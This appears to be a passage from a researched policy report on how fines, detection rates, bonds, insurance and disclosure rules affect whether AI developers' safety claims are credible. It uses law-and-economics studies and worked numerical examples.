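Liars can also avoid detection by choosing what to lie about. Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, argues that when the law sets the same penalty for several kinds of tax evasion, rational taxpayers pick the kind that is hardest to find. Suppose an AI developer faces a $400 million fine for any false claim, and the regulator detects 40% of false test scores but only 10% of false safety claims. The expected penalty is $160 million for lying about a score and $40 million for lying about safety. A regulator could set a higher fine for the claims that are hardest to check. But auditors may also raise the most false alarms about those claims, which would leave only a narrow range of fines that are neither too small nor too large.

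#### Punishing the cover-up

Sanchirico considers punishing concealment as well a weak remedy, because the penalties discourage concealment but also give offenders a reason to hide whatever concealment remains. Congress took this approach after the accounting scandals at Enron and other American companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 broadened the definition of obstruction of justice, and the US Sentencing Commission then effectively doubled the sentence for substantial cases.

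*(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* points out that the law can't punish every form of avoidance, for practical and sometimes constitutional reasons. Deterring only some forms doesn't necessarily reduce avoidance overall or improve deterrence of the original offence.

Sanchirico instead recommends designing investigations and rules of evidence to make concealment harder to sustain, partly by exploiting how easily cooperation among the people involved breaks down. In the running example, if concealment cost twice as much for the same effect, the fine needed to deter all lying would fall from $756 million to $450 million. The smallest expected loss for honest developers would fall from 38% to 22.5% of their gain.

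Another possible response is to punish on weaker evidence. Much of the literature favours a stronger standard of proof than "more likely than not", but Mungan (2018), in *Avoidance, Errors and the Optimal Standard of Proof*, finds that the best standard is weaker than that when offenders can pay to avoid detection. In the running example, a weaker standard would reduce the burden on honest developers only if it raised the detection probability by a larger percentage than it raised the false-alarm probability.

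Honest companies may also spend money to protect themselves from wrongful penalties. Sanchirico notes that innocent people sometimes try to avoid wrongful punishment, though they do less than offenders do. Qazi warns that large penalties can push honest providers into more expensive practices whose main advantage is that they fail fewer audits. False alarms can therefore cost a safe developer money for precautions as well as fines.

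### Ski resorts before and after skiers could easily contradict them

Ski resorts publish daily reports of new snow, which they measure themselves. *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2016) examined these reports from 437 resorts in the United States and Canada between 2004 and 2008. The resorts reported an average of 1.40 inches a day. A US government model estimated 1.22 inches for the same mountains, and nearby weather stations recorded 1.08.

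Some of this difference may be real, because companies build resorts where it snows most. So Zinman and Zitzewitz also compared weekends with weekdays. Resorts have more to gain from exaggerating at weekends, when more people are free to choose where to ski, but snow doesn't fall more heavily then. The resorts reported 0.24 inches more at weekends, or 0.17 inches after an adjustment for the government model's estimates. Most of them seem to have exaggerated little or not at all, while perhaps 10% to 15% added half an inch or more.

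Ski resorts that offered no money-back guarantee exaggerated snowfall by about 0.15 inches more at weekends than those that did. The theory of penalties predicts this, because a guarantee lets disappointed skiers ask for refunds, which makes exaggeration more expensive. But honest resorts may also have been more willing to offer guarantees.

On January 8, 2009, SkiReport.com updated its iPhone app so that skiers could post their own reports from the slopes, which appeared beside the official ones. That March, one skier responded to a claim of 15 inches of snow at Jackson Hole in Wyoming with "more like 0". The update made false reports more likely to be exposed, without any change in the law or in official fines.

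Zinman and Zitzewitz measured its effect by comparing resorts with good iPhone reception to those without. Because coverage maps were unreliable in the mountains, they counted a resort as covered if skiers had posted at least ten reports about things other than snow quality. The online appendix to *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* uses 72,569 daily reports and shows that, after the update, weekend exaggeration fell by 0.17 to 0.24 inches at covered resorts relative to the others, depending on how it is calculated. That drop is about as large as the whole weekend effect in the earlier years.

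In a working paper, Zinman and Zitzewitz (2012) concluded that covered resorts had basically stopped exaggerating weekend snowfall. The published version calls the results "merely suggestive", because covered resorts may have differed in other ways or installed webcams at about the same time. Weekend exaggeration at the other resorts rose by 0.21 to 0.25 inches after the update, in the calculations that estimate it separately. Covered resorts may therefore have avoided an increase rather than exaggerated less than before.

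The working paper also suggests why a small change in detection could matter so much. Over the whole week, each extra inch of snow that a resort reported was associated with 61% more early-morning visits to its website, but at weekends extra inches had no detectable effect. Skiers apparently distrusted weekend reports, so resorts gained little from exaggerating them, and even a small new risk of embarrassment could outweigh that gain. A developer that stands to gain $100 million from a false safety claim would need a much stronger deterrent. Its customers also can't check the claim by direct observation, as skiers can check a snow report.

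### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

The probability of detecting a lie is hard to measure because nobody can count the lies that were never found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) addresses this problem by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron. About a fifth of large American public companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal, they all had to find new auditors, while journalists, investors and short-sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) searched them for other frauds.

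Dyck and colleagues looked at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when this scrutiny started. The companies could not have foreseen the scrutiny, so it could not have deterred these frauds, only exposed more of them. If fraud was equally common among Andersen's former clients and other companies, and the scrutiny exposed all of it at the former clients, then the probability of detection in normal times is the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients. For example, if fraud was exposed at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, the probability would be one-third.

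One-third is in fact their best estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The figure depends on the definition of fraud:

| Measure of misconduct | Estimated detection probability |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| All securities fraud that led to shareholder lawsuits | 47% |
| Cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took accounting or auditing enforcement action | 52% |

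From these estimates, Dyck and colleagues calculate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They use "fraud" loosely, since the companies settled the lawsuits before a court ruled on whether they intended to deceive.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies is plausible despite what happened at Enron, because they looked no worse on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000. The assumption that the scrutiny exposed every fraud is less plausible. If it missed some, the true detection probability is lower than the estimate. The true probability is also lower if the scandal led investigators to look harder at other companies, as it probably did. One-third is therefore best read as an upper limit.

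At that rate, the fine for a company that keeps its gain would need to be at least three times the gain, or $300 million in the running example. The necessary fine is probably larger, because *d* counts only lies that are punished, and some frauds come to light without serious punishment. False safety claims about AI may also be harder to detect than false accounts. Large public companies have outside auditors and follow detailed accounting rules, and lawyers look for grounds to sue them whenever their share price drops sharply. Few people have comparable access to an AI developer's safety tests, or as much to gain from finding a false claim.

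The study doesn't estimate how often honest companies are punished, so it can't show how wide the range of workable fines is. For the measure based on auditors, Dyck and colleagues excluded lawsuits that courts dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million, to remove frivolous cases. But an innocent company may also pay a large settlement to avoid a trial. If one honest company in fifty paid such a settlement, honest companies would lose at least 6% of their gain, and if one in six did, they would lose at least half.

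## Penalties that cannot be made large enough

If a lie has a 10% chance of being detected, deterring every lie in the running example takes a fine of $1 billion, ten times the gain. Regulators often can't impose a fine that large. A statute may set a lower maximum, the company may not own that much, or a court may refuse to order a punishment so out of proportion to the offence. When one state lies to another, there is no court to impose the fine.

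### Statutory ceilings

California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a violation has a 10% chance of being detected, the expected fine is at most $100,000, a thousandth of a $100 million gain. Even a developer certain to be fined for one violation would keep at least $99 million.

The European Union's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion risks a $600 million fine. Its expected penalty is $60 million, above the $50 million at which claims start to be informative, so the credibility of a safety claim rises from 50% to 60%. A start-up with a turnover of $1 billion risks a fine of only $30 million. If it also stands to gain $100 million, its claims are uninformative.

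The table compares several ceilings, in millions of dollars, for a liar that keeps its gain.

| Ceiling | Largest fine | Expected penalty at 10% detection | Credibility | Detection needed to end lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, one violation | 1 | 0.1 | 50% | Impossible |
| 3% of a $1 billion turnover | 30 | 3 | 50% | Impossible |
| Everything a $400 million company owns | 400 | 40 | 50% | 25% |
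| 3% of a $20 billion turnover | 600 | 60 | 60% | 17% |
| $1 million, 1,000 violations | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |

As the last row shows, the way a court counts violations can matter more than the cap. Suppose a developer leaves a false safety statement on its website. If the court counts the statement once, the maximum penalty is $1 million. If it counts each day separately, the maximum reaches $500 million after 500 days, just enough to put claims at the lower threshold, and $1 billion after 1,000 days. If it counts each of 10,000 customers who received the statement, the maximum is $10 billion. But counting more violations doesn't help when each one brings its own gain. If a developer lies about ten models and earns $100 million from each lie, the penalty and the gain both rise tenfold, so the penalty is no larger relative to the gain.

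Contracts can also limit liability. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial terms of mid-2025 capped it at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A customer that paid $1 million a year could usually recover no more than that, however much it had lost by relying on the model.

Even where the law allows an enormous fine, judges and juries may be reluctant to impose it. A fine of ten times the gain punishes one liar for nine others that escaped, which can look unjust. *Everybody Out of the Pool* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1997) cites work by Andreoni (1991) that gives theoretical and empirical reasons to expect very large penalties to reduce conviction rates in criminal cases. If doubling a fine from $500 million to $1 billion halved the chance that a court would impose it, from 10%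 to 5%, the expected penalty would stay at $50 million.

### Companies without the money, and states without a court

A party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay everything it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

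Suppose a developer owns $400 million, including $100 million it gained by lying. A fine can take at most $400 million, so lying is profitable on average unless the probability of detection is at least 25%. More generally, fines can deter a lie only if the gain's share of the company's total worth, including the gain, is no larger than the probability of detection. At 10% detection, fines can't deter a lie that produces more than a tenth of that worth. This condition is hard to meet for a start-up whose value depends mostly on what investors believe about its next model.

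In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the problem of defendants who cannot pay from that of defendants who are not caught, because earlier writers had used the terms for the two interchangeably. The distinction matters here because a larger fine can make up for undetected lies but not for a liar's inability to pay, while better detection helps with both.

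Penalties that rely on a small chance of an enormous award also fail when the developer has limited assets. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a court will count 10,000 violations and a 90% chance that it will count one, the average fine is about $1 billion, which is enough to deter lying if lies have a 10% chance of being detected. But a developer with only $400 million would pay an average of about $41 million if caught, so its expected penalty for lying is about $4 million.

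#### Honesty needs fewer assets than compensation does

Shavell also found that the problem is less severe under negligence, where a party that took proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose $50 million of testing would cut the chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The testing is well worth it for society because it prevents $200 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it saves the developer only 1% of its assets on average, so a developer with less than $5 billion won't pay for it. Under negligence, testing removes the developer's whole 2% risk of losing everything, so a developer needs only $2.5 billion of assets for testing to be worth paying for.

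A penalty for lying works like the negligence rule, because an honest developer never pays it if there are no false alarms. The penalty also doesn't have to match the harm. A company with $1 billion could not fully compensate the victims of a $20 billion accident, but the threat of losing that $1 billion is enough to deter it from a lie that would gain it $100 million and has a 10% chance of being detected.

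Some leading developers are better able than others to pay very large sums. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, while Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to raise the money if their investors stayed calm. These judgements use figures from mid-2025, when OpenAI was projecting that its revenue would triple within a year, so they may already be out of date. Smaller companies that build on AI are often less able to pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) says that AI legal services present a classic judgment-proof problem, because many providers are young companies with little money.

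#### Promises between states

Penalties are hardest to make large enough when the claimant is a powerful state. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they can do so only if they still have the power. Pledging a large sum of money as security may not work either, because if powerful AI made the economy grow enormously, a sum that looks huge today might seem trivial by the time the promise came due.

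Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the feared action difficult or impossible instead of penalizing it. They are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure what AI will make possible or what the United States intends. In those cases, a modest increase in the rivals' confidence might prevent a war, even if the promise was far from fully credible.

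### Awarding a prize when penalties are limited

An audience that can't raise the penalty can sometimes change how it uses the claims. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (2017), Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk study an agency that awards one prize, such as a grant or a job, to one of several candidates. Each candidate knows its own value to the agency, but the agency sees only the candidates' claims. After the award, the agency learns the winner's true value and can destroy a fraction *c* of the winner's gain if the winner lied. This fraction is less than 1 because the winner may have already enjoyed part of the prize, or because the agency may miss the lie or lose in court.

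If the agency simply chose the candidate with the highest claim, all the candidates would end up claiming the maximum and its choice would be random. A weak candidate would almost never win by telling the truth, but by claiming the maximum it would get a real chance of the prize, and it would keep part of the prize even if punished. Once weak candidates exaggerate, middling ones have to do the same, and then the strong ones.

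To keep a weak candidate honest, the agency has to give it at least 1 − *c* times the best candidate's chance of winning. Suppose ten developers compete for a contract, their values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and *c* is 75%. The weakest developer needs at least a quarter of the strongest developer's chance of winning.

With this many candidates, the best rule is a shortlist. The agency asks each developer only whether its value is above two-thirds. It shortlists every developer that says yes and a random selection of about a quarter of the rest, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist. If the shortlist is empty, it picks from all the developers. Lying makes a weak developer four times as likely to win but leaves it with only a quarter of the prize, so it gains nothing. The winner's average value is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a purely random choice and 0.91 if the agency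 knew every developer's value.

With only two developers, the best rule restricts the range of claims instead. The agency accepts claims between 4/9 and 7/9, picks the developer with the higher claim, and breaks ties at random. Developers worth more than 7/9 claim 7/9, those worth less than 4/9 claim 4/9 without penalty, and those in between tell the truth. The winner's average value is 0.65, close to the 0.67 it would be if the agency knew both developers' values.

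Both rules are designed to ignore some differences between candidates. If the agency favoured a developer worth 0.95 over one worth 0.75, the top claim would win more often, making it more tempting. The agency would then have to give the weakest developers better odds to keep them honest, and it would lose more from that than it gained from the finer ranking. For the same reason, more competition eventually stops helping. In this example, the average stays at 0.67 with three or more developers. A larger penalty does help. If *c* were 60%, as with a $60 million expected penalty on a $100 million prize, the average would be 0.61.

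The shortlist would be hard to defend as a way of approving AI models, because in the example a third of the winners would be developers that had admitted to falling below the bar. Checking claims before the award avoids much of this difficulty. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk compare their result with a 2014 model by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, in which the agency pays to verify the highest claim and can refuse the whole prize to a liar. The agency can then distinguish among the best candidates. A regulator that can impose only small fines may therefore do better to check claims before a release than to punish false ones afterwards.

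### Punitive damages for false safety claims

Daughety and Reinganum asked whether having to compensate injured customers would stop a firm from passing off an unsafe product as safe. In their model, the firm knows how safe its product is, sets a price and makes a safety claim. Customers see the price and the claim, and those later hurt can recover only part of their losses. Over a wide range of safety levels, there is no equilibrium in which customers can tell which products are safe.

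A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a product costs $40 to make, and a customer would pay $100 for it if it never hurt anyone. An accident causes $200 in harm to the customer, and the firm pays half. Accidents happen to 5% of customers with the safe version and 20% with the unsafe one. Customers who know which version they are buying will pay up to $95 for the safe one and $80 for the unsafe one. After production costs and expected accident payments, the safe firm earns $50 on each sale at $95. The unsafe firm earns $20 at $80, or $35 if customers believe its product is safe and pay $95.

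Customers can discourage copying by buying less often at the higher price. But the unsafe firm will copy unless sales at $95 fall to 57% of sales at $80, and the safe firm will drop to $80 unless sales at $95 stay above 70% of sales at $80. No level of sales both deters the unsafe firm and keeps the safe firm at $95. The safe firm pays less in compensation, so it earns more on each sale and loses more when sales fall.

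Punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, can solve this problem if they apply only to firms that misrepresented their products. In the example, an extra $33 per accident is enough. If 70% of customers buy at $95, the unsafe firm now earns slightly less by copying than by charging $80 honestly, and the safe firm loses nothing. The penalty can be this small because some cautious customers don't buy. If customers believed every claim and always bought, deterring the lie would take $75 per accident.

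*A Note on Multiple Equilibria and Punitive Damages Rules* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1998) explains that without punitive damages, firms charging their usual prices can reveal their safety only if the safe and unsafe versions of the product are fairly similar. With the right level of punitive damages, they can reveal it however much the versions differ. The 1997 paper also found that competition lowers the punitive damages required. That is encouraging for AI, where several developers compete, though the model assumes that customers bear the harm and take it into account when they buy.

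Punitive damages can also discourage firms from learning about their products. Taylor (1993) observed that plaintiffs in product cases had to prove that the manufacturer knew of the harmful effects, so a firm might avoid safety research to remain unaware of them.

#### When the harm is too large or comes too late

Punitive damages add no penalty for lying when compensation for the harm would already bankrupt the firm. If an unsafe model causes $20 billion of harm and its developer owns $1 billion, compensation leaves nothing for punitive damages to take. The developer loses the same $1 billion whether it lied about the model or admitted the danger. A fine for a false statement avoids this problem only if the regulator discovers the lie before the accident.

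Delay weakens penalties too. If a developer discounts the future at 10% a year, a $1 billion fine ten years away is equivalent to about $386 million today. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty falls from $100 million to $39 million, which is too little to make claims informative. If the company also has a 5% chance each year of closing or paying out its money to shareholders, the expected penalty falls to $23 million.

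Trout cites research on environmental liability that found strong evidence that firms take less care when they can't pay for the damage. Large firms can also limit what they stand to lose by leaving hazardous work to small contractors or subsidiaries with few assets.

### Substitutes for a large fine

#### Bonds

A bond is collateral that a developer posts before making a claim, so the money is available even if the company later fails. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) cites performance bonds in construction and the deposits that financial traders must post, and proposes similar arrangements for AI agents.

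Hua and colleagues built such a system. The provider of an AI agent deposits a reserve and registers promises that software can check, such as a list of people the agent may email. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and puts down a deposit, which they lose if they are wrong. An independent verifier examines the agent's records, which the system makes hard to alter without detection. If the agent broke the promise, or if the provider doesn't produce matching records within three days, the user receives a fixed payout.

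In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected 63.6% of the runs that contained violations and raised false alarms in 6.7% of the others. When the agents had to keep more structured records, detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%. At the lower detection rate, a payout of $157 would be enough to deter a violation worth $100 if users challenged every run, but the payout would have to be $1,572 if they challenged only one in ten. The system also covers only promises that software can check from a record of the agent's actions, which excludes most claims about whether a model is safe.

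A bond guarantees that a penalty will be paid but does not increase it. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the bond must cover all outstanding claims plus the largest possible new one, but losses above the posted limit remain uncovered.

Unlike a fine, a bond costs honest developers money. Suppose locking up money costs a developer 5% a year. With a 10% chance of detection, the $1 billion bond needed would cost a safe developer $50 million for one year, leaving it no better off than if nobody could verify anything. With a 50% chance, the bond would be $200 million and cost $10 million. Shavell similarly objects that minimum asset requirements exclude companies able to pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case.

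#### Insurance

Insurance can make far more money available than a company owns, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. The law may therefore have to make insurance compulsory. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), Shavell found that such a requirement tends to improve incentives to reduce risk if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them if insurers cannot.

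Likewise, insurance makes safety claims more credible only if the insurer can tell safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose that a developer must insure against a $10 billion accident, which has a yearly probability of 0.1% with a safe model and 1% with an unsafe one. An insurer that can tell them apart charges $10 million for the safe model and $100 million for the unsafe one, so the audience can infer from the premium whether a model is safe. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone the average, $55 million, and the audience learns nothing. However, insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, which, as Trout argues, makes their public assessments more credible.

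Insurers normally cover accidents, not deliberate wrongdoing, so a policy would pay for the harm an unsafe model caused but not the developer's fine for lying. Trout also notes that existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against AI catastrophes. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends requiring the major developers to insure against such catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer they own jointly.

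#### Personal liability

Executives usually receive only a small part of what their company gains by lying, so a much smaller penalty can deter them. An executive who owns 1% of the developer gains $1 million from a $100 million lie, and a personal fine of $10 million would cancel that gain if 10% of lies are detected. The company could undo this by reimbursing the fine or paying a larger bonus, but it can't serve a prison sentence for the executive. Shavell suggests the threat of prison might deter people who have too few assets to fear a fine, though he notes such punishment is costly for society. If false alarms are common, personal penalties may also make honest executives unwilling to sign any safety claim.

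#### Lost markets and lost trust

Excluding a company from a market takes away its future profits, which may be worth much more than the cash it has now. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk mention a vendor that made about $106,000 by tampering with more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria. The US Agency for International Development barred the vendor from further work. A regulator could similarly suspend sales of an AI model after a false safety claim. But suspension also hurts customers who depend on the model, so a developer may doubt that the regulator would impose it, especially if the model is widely used.

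Loss of reputation doesn't require a regulator, and it can add to a fine that is already at its maximum. If exposure would cost the developer $400 million in lost business on top of the maximum fine of $600 million, the total of $1 billion would be enough to deter all lying when the chance of detection is 10%. The threat may be weaker in a crowded industry, because research that Trout reviews found that reputation improves product safety less as competition increases.

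### Lying about which model is running

An operator may agree to terms with a customer or an insurer for one AI model and then run a cheaper, less reliable one. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) calculates the smallest penalty that would deter this. An agent's operator declares which model the agent uses, and the insurer sets its terms accordingly. The insurer monitors how often the agent produces unusable output or attempts destructive actions, and charges a penalty if the pattern doesn't fit the declared model.

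To deter a lie, the penalty must be at least the gain from it divided by the chance of detection. This minimum differs for each model that an operator might secretly use, so the penalty has to match the highest one. Suppose one substitute would save the operator $50,000 and the insurer would detect it half the time, while another would save $20,000 and the insurer would detect it 5% of the time. The required penalties are $100,000 and $400,000, so the less profitable substitute determines how large the penalty must be.

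This calculation assumes that the insurer never penalizes an honest declaration. As with Qazi's collateral, no penalty will deter a profitable substitution if it leaves no trace in the agent's behaviour. The insurer would then have to find a better test, stop offering special terms for the model that operators falsely claim to use, or accept that some operators will lie.

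## Silence, vague wording and avoiding tests

An unsafe developer can avoid penalties for false statements by staying silent, wording its claims so loosely that nobody could prove them false, or skipping the tests that would reveal the danger. These tactics work on a rational audience only if some safe developers behave the same way. Otherwise the audience would conclude from silence, vagueness or a lack of tests that the developer is unsafe.

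### When silence is a confession

Economists have a general version of this argument, which applies when nobody can fake evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with showing that claimants who can prove any true claim end up revealing all their evidence.

Suppose developers' safety scores are evenly spread between 0 and 100, and each developer can prove its score and wants the highest possible rating. If they all stayed silent, the audience would rate each at 50, so those scoring above 50 would publish. The remaining silent developers would average 25, so those scoring above 25 would publish too. This process, called unravelling, continues until every developer scoring above zero has a reason to publish. A penalty large enough to deter every lie has the same effect as proof, because the audience can then trust any score a developer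 announces.

Unravelling stops early if a silent developer might have no score to report. Dye (1985) studied claimants who may lack evidence and cannot prove that they lack it, so those with bad evidence can pretend to have none. Suppose one developer in ten has never run the test. Developers scoring below 24 then stay silent, and the audience rates all silent developers at 24. A developer with a score of 5 gains 19 points by staying silent. If half of all developers were untested, the cutoff would be 41. A developer can also hide part of its evidence, like a trader who conceals a run of low returns by pretending to have a shorter record.

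The other classic obstacle is the cost of disclosure, which may include preparing the evidence and revealing something useful to competitors. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of ten points, those scoring below 20 stay silent even if everyone has run the test. If one developer in ten is also untested, the cutoff rises to 35.

False alarms add to this cost. With the accurate audit described earlier and a $250 million fine, an honest developer that makes a claim expects to lose $12.5 million to false alarms. If each point of its safety rating is worth $1 million, developers scoring below 25 would rather stay silent than report their true scores. The penalty can therefore make silence less suspicious, because it gives honest developers a reason not to make claims.

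Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat both obstacles as versions of one problem, in which each claimant has a disclosure cost that the audience cannot see. In Dye's model, that cost is either zero or infinite. They also prove that unravelling can happen even when disclosure is costly. If disastrous outcomes are common enough, the audience thinks so badly of a silent company that publishing is worth the cost. When they fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which a single fixed cost could not explain.

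Evidence from consumer markets also suggests that unravelling is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) cites nutrition-label research that found that makers of healthier foods tend to disclose voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often do not. It predicts that AI suppliers will publish favourable benchmark results and under-report limitations and safety risks.

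### Warnings that help a rival

A laboratory can also stay silent about a true and alarming finding. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory with verifiable evidence that its model has a dangerous capability. A public warning helps defenders, for example by letting them patch vulnerable software. But advanced projects produce such evidence more often, so a rival may infer from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up its research.

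In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding cites this as an example of how a competitor might read a safety warning as an advertisement for a technical advance.

In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with evidence of danger are advanced. The rival gains by speeding up only if the laboratory that warned is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If every laboratory with evidence warned, the rival would always speed up. The rival speeding up would harm an advanced laboratory three times as much as any other, so advanced laboratories are more reluctant to warn. In equilibrium, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence warn, compared with 28% of the others. A laboratory that warns is therefore exactly 60% likely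 to be advanced, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

A penalty for false statements cannot help here because every warning is true and most laboratories say nothing. Rewarding laboratories for issuing warnings has mixed results. With the smaller reward, warnings reduce the chance of an accident by 0.02 percentage points. With the larger reward, 33% of advanced laboratories and 50% of the others warn, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and warnings increase the chance of an accident by 0.08 points.

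The results improve in the same example if laboratories can also report privately to a smaller group of defenders, for the same smaller reward. Reporting rises to 31% among advanced laboratories and 33% among the others. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows to 0.16 points.

Ding also proves that if a laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings always make accidents less likely. Such a laboratory would warn only if the extra protection outweighed the danger from a faster rival. These figures illustrate a theory and do not measure how real laboratories behave. The model also assumes that warnings contain no direct information about progress, whereas Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its announcement. Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether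 the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

### Claims too vague to prove false

Vague wording lowers the chance that a false claim is detected. An auditor can test the claim "our model refused 98% of these 1,000 requests", but would struggle to disprove "we believe our safeguards are robust", because "robust" has no agreed meaning. The second statement is also an opinion, so a regulator might have to show that the company did not believe it.

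Suppose the fine is $250 million, and a false claim has a 40% chance of being detected if it is precise and a 5% chance if it is vague. The expected penalty is $100 million for a false precise claim, enough to deter every such lie, but only $12.5 million for a false vague one. If all safe developers made precise claims, a rational audience would assume that vague ones came from unsafe developers.

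But suppose the lawyers at half of the safe developers insist on vague wording. If every unsafe developer copies it, a third of vague claims come from safe developers. Such a claim is worth about $33 million, so an unsafe developer makes about $21 million after the expected fine, compared with nothing from a precise lie. The cautious safe developers also lose heavily, because a precise claim would have earned them up to $100 million. The audience can therefore infer that a vague claim comes from an unsafe developer only if safe developers are willing to make precise ones.

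Stating a probability does not avoid the problem. Corts, an economist who has studied false advertising, considers a firm that truthfully states the probability that its product is good. If the regulator cannot verify that probability, the firm could have exaggerated it without penalty, so the statement is not credible. If the regulator instead treats the statement as a promise that the product is good, the firm risks the same penalty as if it had not hedged.

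Courts have had similar trouble with optimistic language in companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports. *Does Expected Shareholder Litigation Affect Corporate ESG Reporting?* (Lei, Shu and Thomas, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a long debate over whether such statements matter to investors' decisions or are merely "aspirational". Courts have interpreted the law inconsistently, so a company can publish an optimistic statement and later argue that no reasonable investor would have relied on it.

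Commitments can be ambiguous as well. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" to "high-risk" models lets the developer decide later which models and safeguards it meant. A condition that can be read two ways has the same effect, which became an issue in the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor can check such a promise only if the developer defined its terms before it knew how the model would perform.

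#### Whether California's ban discourages discussion of risk

California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Critics argue that this gives companies another reason to avoid the subject, especially in interviews and blog posts, where they have no duty to discuss it. Defenders reply that large developers cannot avoid it completely, because the same law requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments for specific models.

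The reply is convincing for the required documents. A developer that has to report its assessment cannot stay silent and pass for a company with nothing to report, and the ban on false statements gives readers some reason to believe the report. How much they learn still depends on how much detail the state requires, because a company could comply with a summary that reveals little if the requirement is loosely worded.

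The reply does not apply to voluntary remarks, which the ban can only discourage. The risk to a sincere speaker is probably small, since fines are at most $1 million per violation and the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. But company lawyers may advise executives to say nothing, particularly if a frank remark might contradict the published framework. The state could limit this effect by requiring more disclosures in the official documents, where companies have to make statements anyway.

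### Developers that would rather not know

In practice, a developer has to pay to find out whether its model is safe, and may prefer not to. Most of the examples so far have assumed that each developer already knows.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares two disclosure rules for firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are, and finds that either rule can be better for society. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and hide bad ones, and customers cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never tested. If firms must disclose everything they know, customers learn the bad results too, but firms have less reason to run tests.

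This effect can be strong enough to stop all testing, as a version of the running example shows. Suppose no developer knows whether its model is safe, a test costs $20 million, and a developer can prove a good result. A developer that must publish any result earns $50 million if it doesn't test. If it tests, it earns $100 million or nothing with equal probability, which averages $30 million after paying for the test. Every developer therefore does better by not testing, and the audience learns nothing.

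Testing becomes worthwhile if developers are allowed to hide bad results. A developer that tests while the others do not has a 50% chance of earning $100 million. Otherwise it stays silent and still earns $50 million, so it averages $55 million after paying for the test. Once other developers test too, the audience becomes suspicious of silence, which makes testing even more attractive. All the developers end up testing, and the audience learns which models are safe, even though no law requires anyone to reveal a bad result.

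This example is extreme because the gain is exactly proportional to the audience's belief. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms still benefit somewhat from testing under mandatory disclosure because they can adjust their prices to the results. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could perfectly control how much firms tested.

#### Good faith and the smoking gun

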